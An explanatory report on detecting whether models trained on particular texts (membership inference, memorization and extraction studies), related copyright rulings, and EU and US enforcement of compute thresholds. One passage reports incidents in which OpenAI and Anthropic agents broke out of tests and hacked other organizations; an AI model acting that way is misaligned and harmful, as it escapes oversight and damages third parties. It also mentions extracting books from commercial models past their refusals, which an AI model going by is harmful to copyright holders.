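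A high score alone doesn't show that a model trained on a book, because a capable model can often tell an author's prose from a machine's paraphrase. GPT-4o chose the original 78% of the time even in books published after its training cutoff, the date of the latest data that OpenAI says it used for pre-training. The researchers therefore compared each model's scores on books from before and after its cutoff. They excluded books from the cutoff year, leaving 19 older books and 5 newer ones for GPT-4o.

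They measured the difference by AUROC, a score for how well a test separates two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen older book scores higher than a randomly chosen newer one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and 1.0 means every older book scored higher than every newer one. The AUROC figures in the table are for paywalled text.

| Model | Training cutoff | AUROC | 95% interval | Correct answers on newer books |
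|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.82 | 0.60 to 0.96 | 78% |
| GPT-4o Mini | October 2023 | 0.56 | 0.28 to 0.83 | 57% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | 0.54 | 0.28 to 0.77 | 31% |

For GPT-4o, the older book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs, an AUROC of about 0.82. When the researchers randomly shuffled the older and newer labels, only 1.4% of the shuffles gave an AUROC that high. They tested three models, so the chance that at least one would do this well by luck is about 4%. The result doesn't depend on a single book, since removing any one left the AUROC between 0.79 and 0.87. Paraphrases from two other models gave somewhat higher scores than Claude's.

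The study's biggest weakness is that it included only five newer books. Two had been partly available before the cutoff, because O'Reilly publishes draft chapters early. If OpenAI trained on the drafts, the study understates the difference between the two groups. Removing one of the two books, *Building Green Software*, raises the AUROC for all text, free and paywalled, from 0.79 to 0.86. But the researchers discovered the drafts only after seeing odd results, and removing both books would leave only three newer ones for the comparison.

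GPT-4o's AUROC was lower for the free previews, at 0.64. This gap is weak evidence that OpenAI trained on pirated copies of the complete books, because the previews consist largely of chapter openings, which differ in style from the rest. When the researchers compared the last free passage in each chapter with the first paywalled one, the free passages scored slightly higher. The study therefore gives some evidence that GPT-4o trained on text from these books, but little about how OpenAI got the text. All of the books were in LibGen, a pirate library, but excerpts could also have reached OpenAI through web pages that quoted them or users who pasted them into a chat.

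Rosenblat and colleagues call their finding preliminary. They disclose that Tim O'Reilly is the chief executive of O'Reilly Media and that the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. They published their code and numerical results, so others can check the statistics, but they could not publish most of the text because of copyright.

The AUROC also describes the 19 older books as a group. It doesn't show which of them OpenAI used, so an author would need more evidence about their own book.

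### How membership inference works

The quiz is a form of membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) described an early version in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. A model's predictions are often more accurate or more confident on its training examples than on similar ones, because training reduces its mistakes on those particular examples. Shokri and colleagues trained a second model to recognize this difference and tried it on models they had built with commercial services from Google and Amazon. One of their datasets contained hospital discharge records, so learning that someone's record was in the data would reveal a hospital stay.

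For a language model, the simplest version measures how badly the model predicts each next word of a text, a quantity called the loss. A low loss suggests that the model has trained on the text. But a list of the months has a low loss in any model, so stronger tests ask how unusual the loss is for that particular text:

strength of evidence = probability of this loss if the model trained on the text / probability of this loss if it did not

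Researchers estimate the two probabilities by training many similar models, some with the text and some without it. Outsiders can't do this for a commercial model, because they don't know its other training data and can't afford the computing power.

### Texts from different years

Many researchers compare old texts with new ones instead, as Rosenblat and colleagues did. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) showed how unreliable this can be in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They wrote simple programs to tell apart the two groups of texts in eight published datasets used to evaluate membership tests, without consulting any model. On all eight, their programs beat the best published result.

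One dataset contained passages from older books and from books first published in 2023 or later. The best membership test had an AUROC of 0.880 on this dataset, while a program that only counted words reached 0.914. The word-counting program still reached 0.803 when tested only on authors whose writing it had not learned from. In a dataset of Wikipedia articles, word counts identified 94.7% of the older articles at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the best membership test identified 43.2%.

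Even a one-month gap between texts can matter. Another dataset contained research papers from February and March 2023, and the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4", which came out that month, or a label used for submissions to one conference. Neither approach worked well on these papers, but the word-based program did slightly better. When word choice alone can separate two groups, a membership test that also separates them may have detected only their difference in age.

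The O'Reilly quiz is less vulnerable to this problem because the model has to pick the original paragraph out from paraphrases that mention the same products and dates. Das and colleagues expected a book dataset from the quiz's inventors to have the same flaw as the other datasets, but didn't test it.

A book's age could still affect the quiz results, because GPT-4o knows more about software from before October 2023 than about later software. If a paraphrase slightly garbles a technical term, GPT-4o may be more likely to reject it when it knows the subject, which it could have learned from manuals and forum posts without training on the book.

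Rosenblat and colleagues checked for gradual changes in language by repeating the test with false, earlier cutoffs. Single paragraphs then gave an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.58, compared with 0.635 at the real cutoff, so gradual change in language is an unlikely explanation. The check doesn't rule out the model's familiarity with the subject, which would also fall at the real cutoff. GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff and showed almost no effect, which counts against both explanations. However, a smaller model may know less about the software as well as remember less of the books.

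### Why nobody knows the rate of false alarms

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better datasets won't solve the problem. To convince a judge, a book's author has to show that the test has a low false-alarm rate. Measuring that rate directly would require retraining the model many times without the book. Testing other texts the developer can't have used is a poor substitute, because the model may respond differently to the book for reasons other than having trained on it.

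Some researchers choose texts from just before and just after the model's training cutoff to reduce the effect of age differences. But the developer may have collected texts from that source a year before the cutoff, in which case the training data would include none of the chosen texts even if it included older ones. Recent texts have also had less time to spread online, so a model is less likely to have memorized them.

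Other tests compare a published text with the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen "Leo Osborne", and that a developer removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter books from its training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to the Leo Osborne version, because the web is full of reviews and fan pages that use the published name, and the model can learn from those.

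Near copies cause a similar problem. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) found that tests often flag examples that merely resemble something in the training data. It points out that an accused company could use this weakness to discredit an investigator in court. A test might wrongly flag a book because the training data contained a revised edition of it or a long quotation from it.

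Zhang and colleagues argue convincingly that these tests can't serve as proof. A result that falls short of proof can still help a regulator choose which company to ask for records, since that choice doesn't require knowing the exact false-alarm rate. The O'Reilly finding would be a reasonable basis for such a request.

### How well a strong test works

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well a strong test works when the researchers control the training. They trained more than 4,000 language models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each model trained on a random half of a collection of web texts, so the researchers knew exactly which texts it had used, and those texts didn't differ in age or style from the rest. They compared each model under test with 128 others.

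Developers of large models often go through their training data only once. Under those conditions, the highest AUROC at any model size was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model reached only 0.553. Repetition made the texts easier to detect. For one model, the AUROC rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten.

Even the test's strongest results were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts it flagged most strongly in one model, 287 had not been in the training data. Half of all the texts tested were training texts. If only a tenth had been, about 78% of flags this strong would have been wrong.

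Frontier models are far larger than these, so the exact figures may not carry over. But outsiders testing a commercial model can't train comparison models, so they have to use weaker tests.

Combining many passages from one book makes the test more accurate. In the O'Reilly study, GPT-4o's AUROC on paywalled text was 0.64 for single paragraphs and 0.82 when the researchers averaged the paragraphs of each book. However, paragraphs from the same book aren't independent evidence. For all text, the 95% interval for the single-paragraph AUROC is 0.62 to 0.65 if the researchers treat every paragraph as independent, but about 0.50 to 0.75 if they resample whole books.

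The quiz will also become less useful as models improve. Rosenblat and colleagues estimate that once a model identifies more than 96% of the originals in books it can't have trained on, there may be too little room for it to score higher on older books.

### Books that a model can reproduce

A model that recites a long passage gives much better evidence. Zhang and colleagues consider such evidence sound, because a text can usually continue in an enormous number of ways and a model is very unlikely to hit on the right one by luck. Roughly:

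false-alarm rate ≈ number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If each of the next 50 tokens had only two plausible options, there would be 2^50, or about 10^15, possible continuations, and someone who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of getting the right one by accident. This estimate assumes that all continuations are equally likely, so it doesn't apply to a standard legal notice or a list of numbers. It also doesn't apply if the prompt contains the text that the model is supposed to supply.

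*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that circulated through file sharing. The researchers divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%. A model reaches 0.1% only if it gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of about 87% on average.

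They also tried the method on books published in 2025, after Meta had trained its Llama 3.1 models. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, no passage reached the threshold. In one of these books, the most probable of the roughly 62,000 remaining passages was about ten trillion times less probable than the threshold. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only famous quotations from one Books3 title, such as verses from the King James Bible.

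Cooper and colleagues state that all three models in the following table trained on Books3, which contains both books. The figures are the share of each book that the model reproduces with a probability of at least 1%.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

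Llama 3.1 70B has memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter*. Using only the opening words as a prompt, researchers got it to produce a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, which nobody could reasonably attribute to luck. The same model can reproduce almost none of *Sandman Slim*, although that book was also in its training data. This test would have given Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim* and was one of the authors suing Meta, no evidence to show the court.

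Long word-for-word reproduction is therefore strong evidence that a developer used a text, but failure to reproduce a text is almost no evidence that the developer didn't use it. Most of the 200 books resemble *Sandman Slim* in how little of them the model memorized. Across Books3, Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of the sampled passages.

The result also depends on the length of the prompts. Llama 3.1 70B reproduced about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A tester who used only the short prompts would have greatly underestimated how much of the novel the model had memorized.

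Hayes and colleagues found that a statistical test can detect that a text was in the training data even when extracting the text is impossible in practice. They checked the 713 training texts that their test had correctly flagged with the most confidence. Extracting even the easiest one would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

A model can also learn a passage from a source other than the book. The seven largest models that Cooper and colleagues tested had all memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which contain famous quotations found across the web. A model that could recite only those parts might never have trained on the novel. Quotations are much less likely to explain how a model can reproduce a complete book, but the developer could have found the full text on an ordinary website, in a pirate library or in a licensed collection, and the model's output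 would look the same in each case.

Commercial models are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse requests to recite books and may also filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) still obtained large parts of some copyrighted books from commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*, though most of their attempts yielded far less. A commercial model's refusal to recite a book is even weaker evidence that the book was absent from the training data than an open-weight model's failure to recite it, because the developer may be blocking text the model has memorized.

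### Marks planted in advance

Authors can solve the false-alarm problem by adding something random to a text before anyone collects it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. A model that didn't train on the article has no reason to prefer the real number to any of the other possibilities. The tester ranks the possible numbers by how probable the model finds them, and flags the model if the real one is among the top k:

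false-alarm rate ≤ k / N

N is the number of possible marks, here a billion. If the tester accepts any rank in the top 10 million, the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, which can be calculated without training another model. With a billion possible marks, a publisher that tests many articles can easily set a stricter limit.

The guarantee requires a truly random choice and a mark that doesn't influence other texts. A memorable phrase would be a bad mark because readers might repeat it. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting a meaningless string in the hidden code of a web page, where a program collecting text would pick it up but a reader would not see it.

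The formula limits false accusations, but it doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a developer who used the text. A number that appears once among trillions of tokens may leave no measurable trace. Repeating it would make detection more likely, though developers may remove repeated text when they clean their data.

The test also requires the probabilities a model assigns to chosen text. Most commercial APIs no longer provide these, so the method is mainly useful for open-weight models.

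A publisher can also spread the mark through its prose. Software randomly divides the vocabulary into two lists and slightly favors words from one list, and a model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues cite research that detected such watermarks when they covered as little as 5% of the training text. But no single author or ordinary publisher could supply 5% of the data that DeepSeek reported for V3, which would be 740 billion tokens, or more than 7 million books of 100,000 tokens each.

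Marks also can't help with books that developers have already collected. Nobody can now add one to the copies of the O'Reilly books that were circulating before October 2023.

### What courts have established

On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in the lyrics of nine German songs. GEMA, which collects royalties for musicians, brought the case. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The court largely upheld GEMA's claims for damages, for information and for an order to stop, but dismissed its claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them.

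The Regional Court Munich I was convinced that the models behind ChatGPT 4 and 4o contained the lyrics at issue in reproducible form, and it treated this as copying under German law, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court disagreed with OpenAI, which had argued that its models reflect what they learn from all their training data and don't store particular texts, and that users are responsible for what their prompts produce, as CGTN (2025) reported.

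The GEMA judgment against OpenAI is less useful as a precedent for proving what was in a model's training data. Klos (2025), in *Open AI must pay GEMA licence fee for ChatGPT*, reports that neither side disputed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics, so the judges didn't have to infer it from ChatGPT's answers. They decided whether a model that can reproduce a text contains a copy of it.

Their ruling isn't final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges mentioned a Hungarian case before the European Court of Justice that would clarify some of the legal questions.

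The Munich Regional Court has since ruled against Suno, which makes an AI music generator, and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, July 31, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the judges compared the model to an MP3 file, which preserves a recognizable song without keeping every detail. They also found that Suno had taken the songs from YouTube by getting around its download restrictions, which no test of the model's output could have shown. The Freelance adds that the judges' view of memorization contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty, so courts don't yet agree on whether a model contains copies of its training data.

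In the United States, court-ordered disclosure has revealed more about training data than tests of models have. Courts there can require each side in a lawsuit to hand over internal documents. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a lawsuit by Richard Kadrey and other authors, these included company emails. Rosenblat and colleagues cite a February 2025 Ars Technica report on the unsealed emails, one of which read "Torrenting from a corporate laptop doesn't feel right". The plaintiffs said Meta had downloaded more than 81.7 terabytes of pirated books.

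In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found in June 2025 that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had kept copies even after deciding not to train on them. A download record therefore doesn't prove that a lab trained on a book. To prove that, authors also need records of which files went into which model.

The courts in both American cases ruled that training can be fair use, a legal exception to copyright, though with limits. Ahmed and colleagues note that both courts said the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The results of Cooper and colleagues suggest that such evidence would exist for some famous books but not for most others.

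Cooper and colleagues argue that it is hard for authors to sue as a group over memorization, because memorization varies by model and book, so each combination needs its own test. A developer's list of training files can show whether hundreds of thousands of books were in the training data, including those that the model can't reproduce. It can also show where the copies came from.

Court-ordered disclosure is still a form of cooperation, though a reluctant one. It also requires a lawsuit, and the public sees only what the court unseals. EU law now requires developers to publish summaries of their training content even if nobody sues.

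## How the EU could find an undeclared model above its compute threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model carries "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer, or "provider", must then notify the European Commission. If the provider doesn't, the Commission has to learn about the model some other way.

### What counts toward 10^25 FLOP

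The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use two thresholds for training compute. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as general-purpose above 10^23 FLOP. Its provider must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they don't bind providers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

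Providers have two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the 10^25 FLOP threshold, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. Under Article 52 of the Act, the two weeks can start earlier, when the provider learns that the model will meet the threshold. Providers may estimate compute with either of the two standard formulas, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's architecture, and the estimate must be accurate to within 30%. Even an honest provider with complete records could therefore be unsure whether a model is above the threshold if its estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

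The threshold applies to cumulative compute, which under Recital 111 of the Act includes pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training examples that a model produces). Outsiders can easily miss the compute used for synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to generate examples for it. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but an outsider who knew the exact number of parameters and training tokens would calculate only 8 × 10^24.

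A company can also become a provider by training someone else's model further. Under the guidelines, this usually happens if the extra training took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If the company can't know or estimate the original figure and the original model carries systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP instead. To apply this test, an outsider would need evidence that one model came from the other and an estimate of the compute used for the extra training.

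### When an outside estimate is good enough

Epoch AI has published a list, running to mid-2025, of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. It names another 22 that are probably below the threshold but can't confidently be ruled out. Epoch AI labels only nine of the 33 estimates "high-precision", and most of those start from a known parameter count and dataset size. For eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the list gives no figure. Epoch AI includes them because they perform well and their developers had enough chips.

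An estimate shows whether a model is above the threshold only if its whole range is on one side. The table shows the low end of the range for four models under each of Epoch AI's three accuracy grades. The list doesn't include GPT-5, so its figure comes from Epoch AI's wider database.

| Model | Central estimate (FLOP) | Low end, factor of 3 | Low end, factor of 10 | Low end, factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
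| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^24 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

The range for GPT-4's estimated training compute includes the threshold under all three accuracy grades, and the list labels that estimate "low-precision". GPT-5's estimate is 6.6 times the threshold, so its whole range is above the threshold only under the grade that assumes accuracy to within a factor of 3. Grok-3's range is above the threshold under all three grades, though its estimate relies partly on statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

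These grades are generic, and evidence about a particular model can narrow the range. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data analyzed by SemiAnalysis, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most 312 × 10^12 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers. With utilization between 20% and 60%, the hardware formula gives 1.2 to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. This whole range is above the threshold, so most of the remaining doubt is about whether the leak is accurate.

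GPT-4 is only an illustration, because providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the August 2025 cutoff.

The evidence about GPT-5 is less direct. Epoch AI argues that it took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's previous large model, although the list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly below the figure for GPT-5. The GPT-4.5 figure may be too low. In an analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. If training used 16-bit numbers at 30% to 50% utilization, that is roughly 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP. The whole range is above the EU's threshold, but it doesn't tell us much about GPT-5, because a model that used less compute than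 GPT-4.5 could still be above or below the threshold.

Epoch AI also defines training compute more narrowly than the Act does. Its comparison of the two models covers only the final training run, so an estimate made this way may leave out compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU would count. A model estimated to be just below the threshold may therefore be above it under the Act's definition, while an estimate above the threshold is slightly more reliable.

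### Estimates from performance

Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores by leaving out models whose compute was known and estimating their compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0.

That error can put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it. Five of the models in the test were below 10^25 FLOP, and the method put two of them above it. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 instead of 7.9 × 10^24 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, and 2.0 × 10^25 instead of 6.3 × 10^24 for one of Meta's Llama 3 models. A regulator who treated these estimates as proof would have wrongly accused two developers. Five models are too few to give a reliable false-alarm rate.

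Epoch AI doesn't use the method on reasoning models such as o1, which do extra computation when they answer, because their scores may relate differently to training compute. Most leading models now work this way, so the method is less useful for the models regulators care about most.

Another measure of performance became available in November 2026, when OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The loss shows how well each base model predicts text it hasn't trained on, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would suggest a slowdown, however.

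If the figures are right, this is good evidence that something about OpenAI's training changed, but it isn't an estimate of compute. OpenAI could have used much more compute, found better methods or improved its data, and the loss record alone doesn't show how much each contributed. METR could do the analysis only because OpenAI released the figures, and OpenAI chose the test text and which results to include. A developer hiding a large model would have no reason to publish such a record.

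### From suspicion to documents

Like the O'Reilly quiz, an outside estimate of compute can give the Commission a reason to ask questions even if it isn't proof. If the Commission asks about one of Epoch AI's 22 uncertain models and it turns out to be below the threshold, the provider will only have had to do some paperwork.

The AI Act's Scientific Panel can formally raise a suspicion about a model by issuing an alert. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts for the panel, which advises the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules for general-purpose models. Under the Act's *Recital 163*, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, the panel should issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk. A credible estimate that a model's training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP could therefore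 be enough for an alert.

Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of its members to agree before the panel issues a qualified alert. With 60 members, that means 31. The alert must name a contact at the provider and explain the facts and the reasons for suspicion. Article 90, as published on ai-act-law.eu, also lets the panel include information it gathered on its own initiative, which could cover satellite images or published estimates. The AI Office may then use its investigative powers, after informing a board of member-state representatives.

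Other people can also alert the AI Office, which has opened a complaint tool, a channel for companies that build on other providers' models, and a whistleblower tool. An employee who has seen the training logs could report the model's training compute, which Epoch AI can estimate only to within a factor of 10 or more.

The investigation itself can go through several steps:

| Article | What the Commission can do | How it helps with an undeclared model |
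|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | The provider has to give its own compute figure |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with access through an API or to its source code | Tests the model's abilities if the documents are insufficient |
| 93 | Order changes, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Keeps a non-compliant model off the EU market |
| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Penalizes the violation, and also refusals and false answers |

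The demand for documents is the most important step in finding out how much compute a provider used. Providers must keep technical documentation that includes the compute and time used for training, so they can't easily say they never calculated them. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, but only if their models don't carry systemic risk, and whether the model carries systemic risk is the point in dispute.

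An evaluation under Article 92 might make the amount of compute a provider used less important, though it wouldn't reveal that amount. The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk on other criteria, including its capabilities, so a provider that successfully argued that its model was below the threshold could still have the duties that apply above it.

A provider could also lie, and outside estimates would be only a weak check on its answer. If OpenAI declared 9 × 10^24 FLOP for GPT-5, the figure would be about a seventh of Epoch AI's estimate. Erben and colleagues would treat only a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance, so this gap would not count. By that standard, an outsider would need an estimate of about 10^26 FLOP or more to catch a false figure just below the threshold. For smaller models, the Commission would have to look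 for contradictions in the provider's records, such as cloud bills that don't fit the stated training time.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission could not use these powers until August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties began. A later law, the AI Omnibus, seems to have left these powers intact. 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that the law postpones the rules for high-risk AI systems and bans systems that generate nonconsensual sexual images or child abuse material. The article lists Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 as fully in force.

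Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler says the requests show that the office expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models above the threshold got additional questions.

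Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about cybersecurity, access for outside evaluators and how they monitor the use of their models. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, after which the company risks a fine.

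In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had broken out of tests and hacked other organizations. It had found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said on the record that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

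The Commission has used Article 91 but has apparently not yet fined anyone under Article 101. None of the reported requests contains an accusation that a provider concealed a model above the threshold. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson warning that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models."

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). With so few people, the office can't examine every provider's records in depth, but outside estimates could help it decide where to look first.

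A company might train a model far above 10^25 FLOP, use it only internally and argue that it has nothing to declare. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that providers must notify the Commission when they are developing a model with systemic risk. Legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, because they happened during testing. If the investigations open, they may clarify how far the exemption goes.

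### The public summary of training data

Under the rules on data, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the content it used for training, whether or not anyone suspects the provider of anything. The Commission published a template for these summaries on July 24, 2025, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Under the template, larger companies list the top 10% of the domain names they collected web data from, ranked by the amount of content.

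*What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) explains that rules requiring developers to disclose training data are meant to help copyright holders, privacy advocates and researchers check whether developers respected their interests. If a newspaper finds its website in a developer's summary of its training data, the developer has admitted using the site, which would be very hard to establish by testing the model. The newspaper learns much less if its website is missing, because the developer may have collected only a little from it, obtained its articles through another site or improperly left it out of the summary.

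Outsiders can easily check whether a summary exists. Euractiv reports that many developers have given only basic information or none, and that the Commission has contacted those that didn't publish the form. Checking whether a summary is complete is much harder. A publisher could compare the summary with its own server logs, which may show visits from a developer's web crawlers. But a visit doesn't prove the developer trained on the pages, and the logs don't cover copies obtained elsewhere.

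The tests from the previous section can sometimes expose an omission from the summary, but they can't confirm that the summary is complete. For example, if a model reproduces most of a novel and the summary lists no source that could contain it, the Commission would have good reason to ask questions.

The AI Office can request the underlying records, but under Recital 108 of the Act it should monitor compliance without assessing the training data work by work. Authors who want to know whether a particular book was in the data will still mostly depend on their own tests and on lawsuits.

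Orr also objects that the summaries leave out the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset. Two developers could list the same websites but filter the text very differently, and a reader would learn little from either summary about how the models were trained.

### California and Congress

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Its strictest duties apply to developers above the threshold with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama, Chen and Xu, 2026) summarizes SB 53 for AI companies' staff, along with the EU's code of practice and laws from New York and Illinois.

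An estimate precise enough to show that a model is above the EU's threshold may not be precise enough for California's higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On Epoch AI's list, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have central estimates above California's threshold. GPT-4.5 is clearly above the EU's threshold, but its estimated range of 9 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^26 FLOP includes California's. GPT-5's central estimate is below California's threshold, but the model would be above it if the true figure were twice the estimate.

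SB 53 protects whistleblowers at frontier developers and lets California's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives the state no power comparable to the AI Office's to order a model evaluation. If a developer did not disclose a model above the threshold, an employee would probably be the state's best source.

Congress hasn't passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations but no binding federal safety standards.

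The third proposal, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If those evaluators could see training logs and watch runs in progress, they wouldn't need to infer compute from satellite images or benchmark scores, and they could learn about a model before its release. The government would still have to know which companies to send them to, and it might miss a new company training on rented chips. Finding such a company would again depend on cloud records, tips and outside estimates. Most of the draft's measures wouldn't take effect until 18 months after it became law.

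## A treaty limit on training, policed from outside

The European Commission can order a company to hand over its records, but no government can do that to another government. Countries that agreed to limit AI training would need some other way to check on each other. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the full text of such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that outperforms people at every cognitive task. No country has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. The treaty would be a demanding test of outside monitoring because its limits are precise and far below what frontier developers already use.

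### What the draft would forbid

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no approval. Nobody could use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. DeepSeek-V3's training run, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the parameter formula, would have been illegal.

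Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. The compute needed to get the same result also falls by a factor of about three each year. The draft therefore also bans research that would make training more efficient.

Other countries can't easily check how many FLOP a training run used, so the draft also controls the machines. Within 120 days, every cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a registered facility that other countries can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would break this rule by accident. The number comes from a simple calculation, which assumes 8-bit numbers and 50% utilization:

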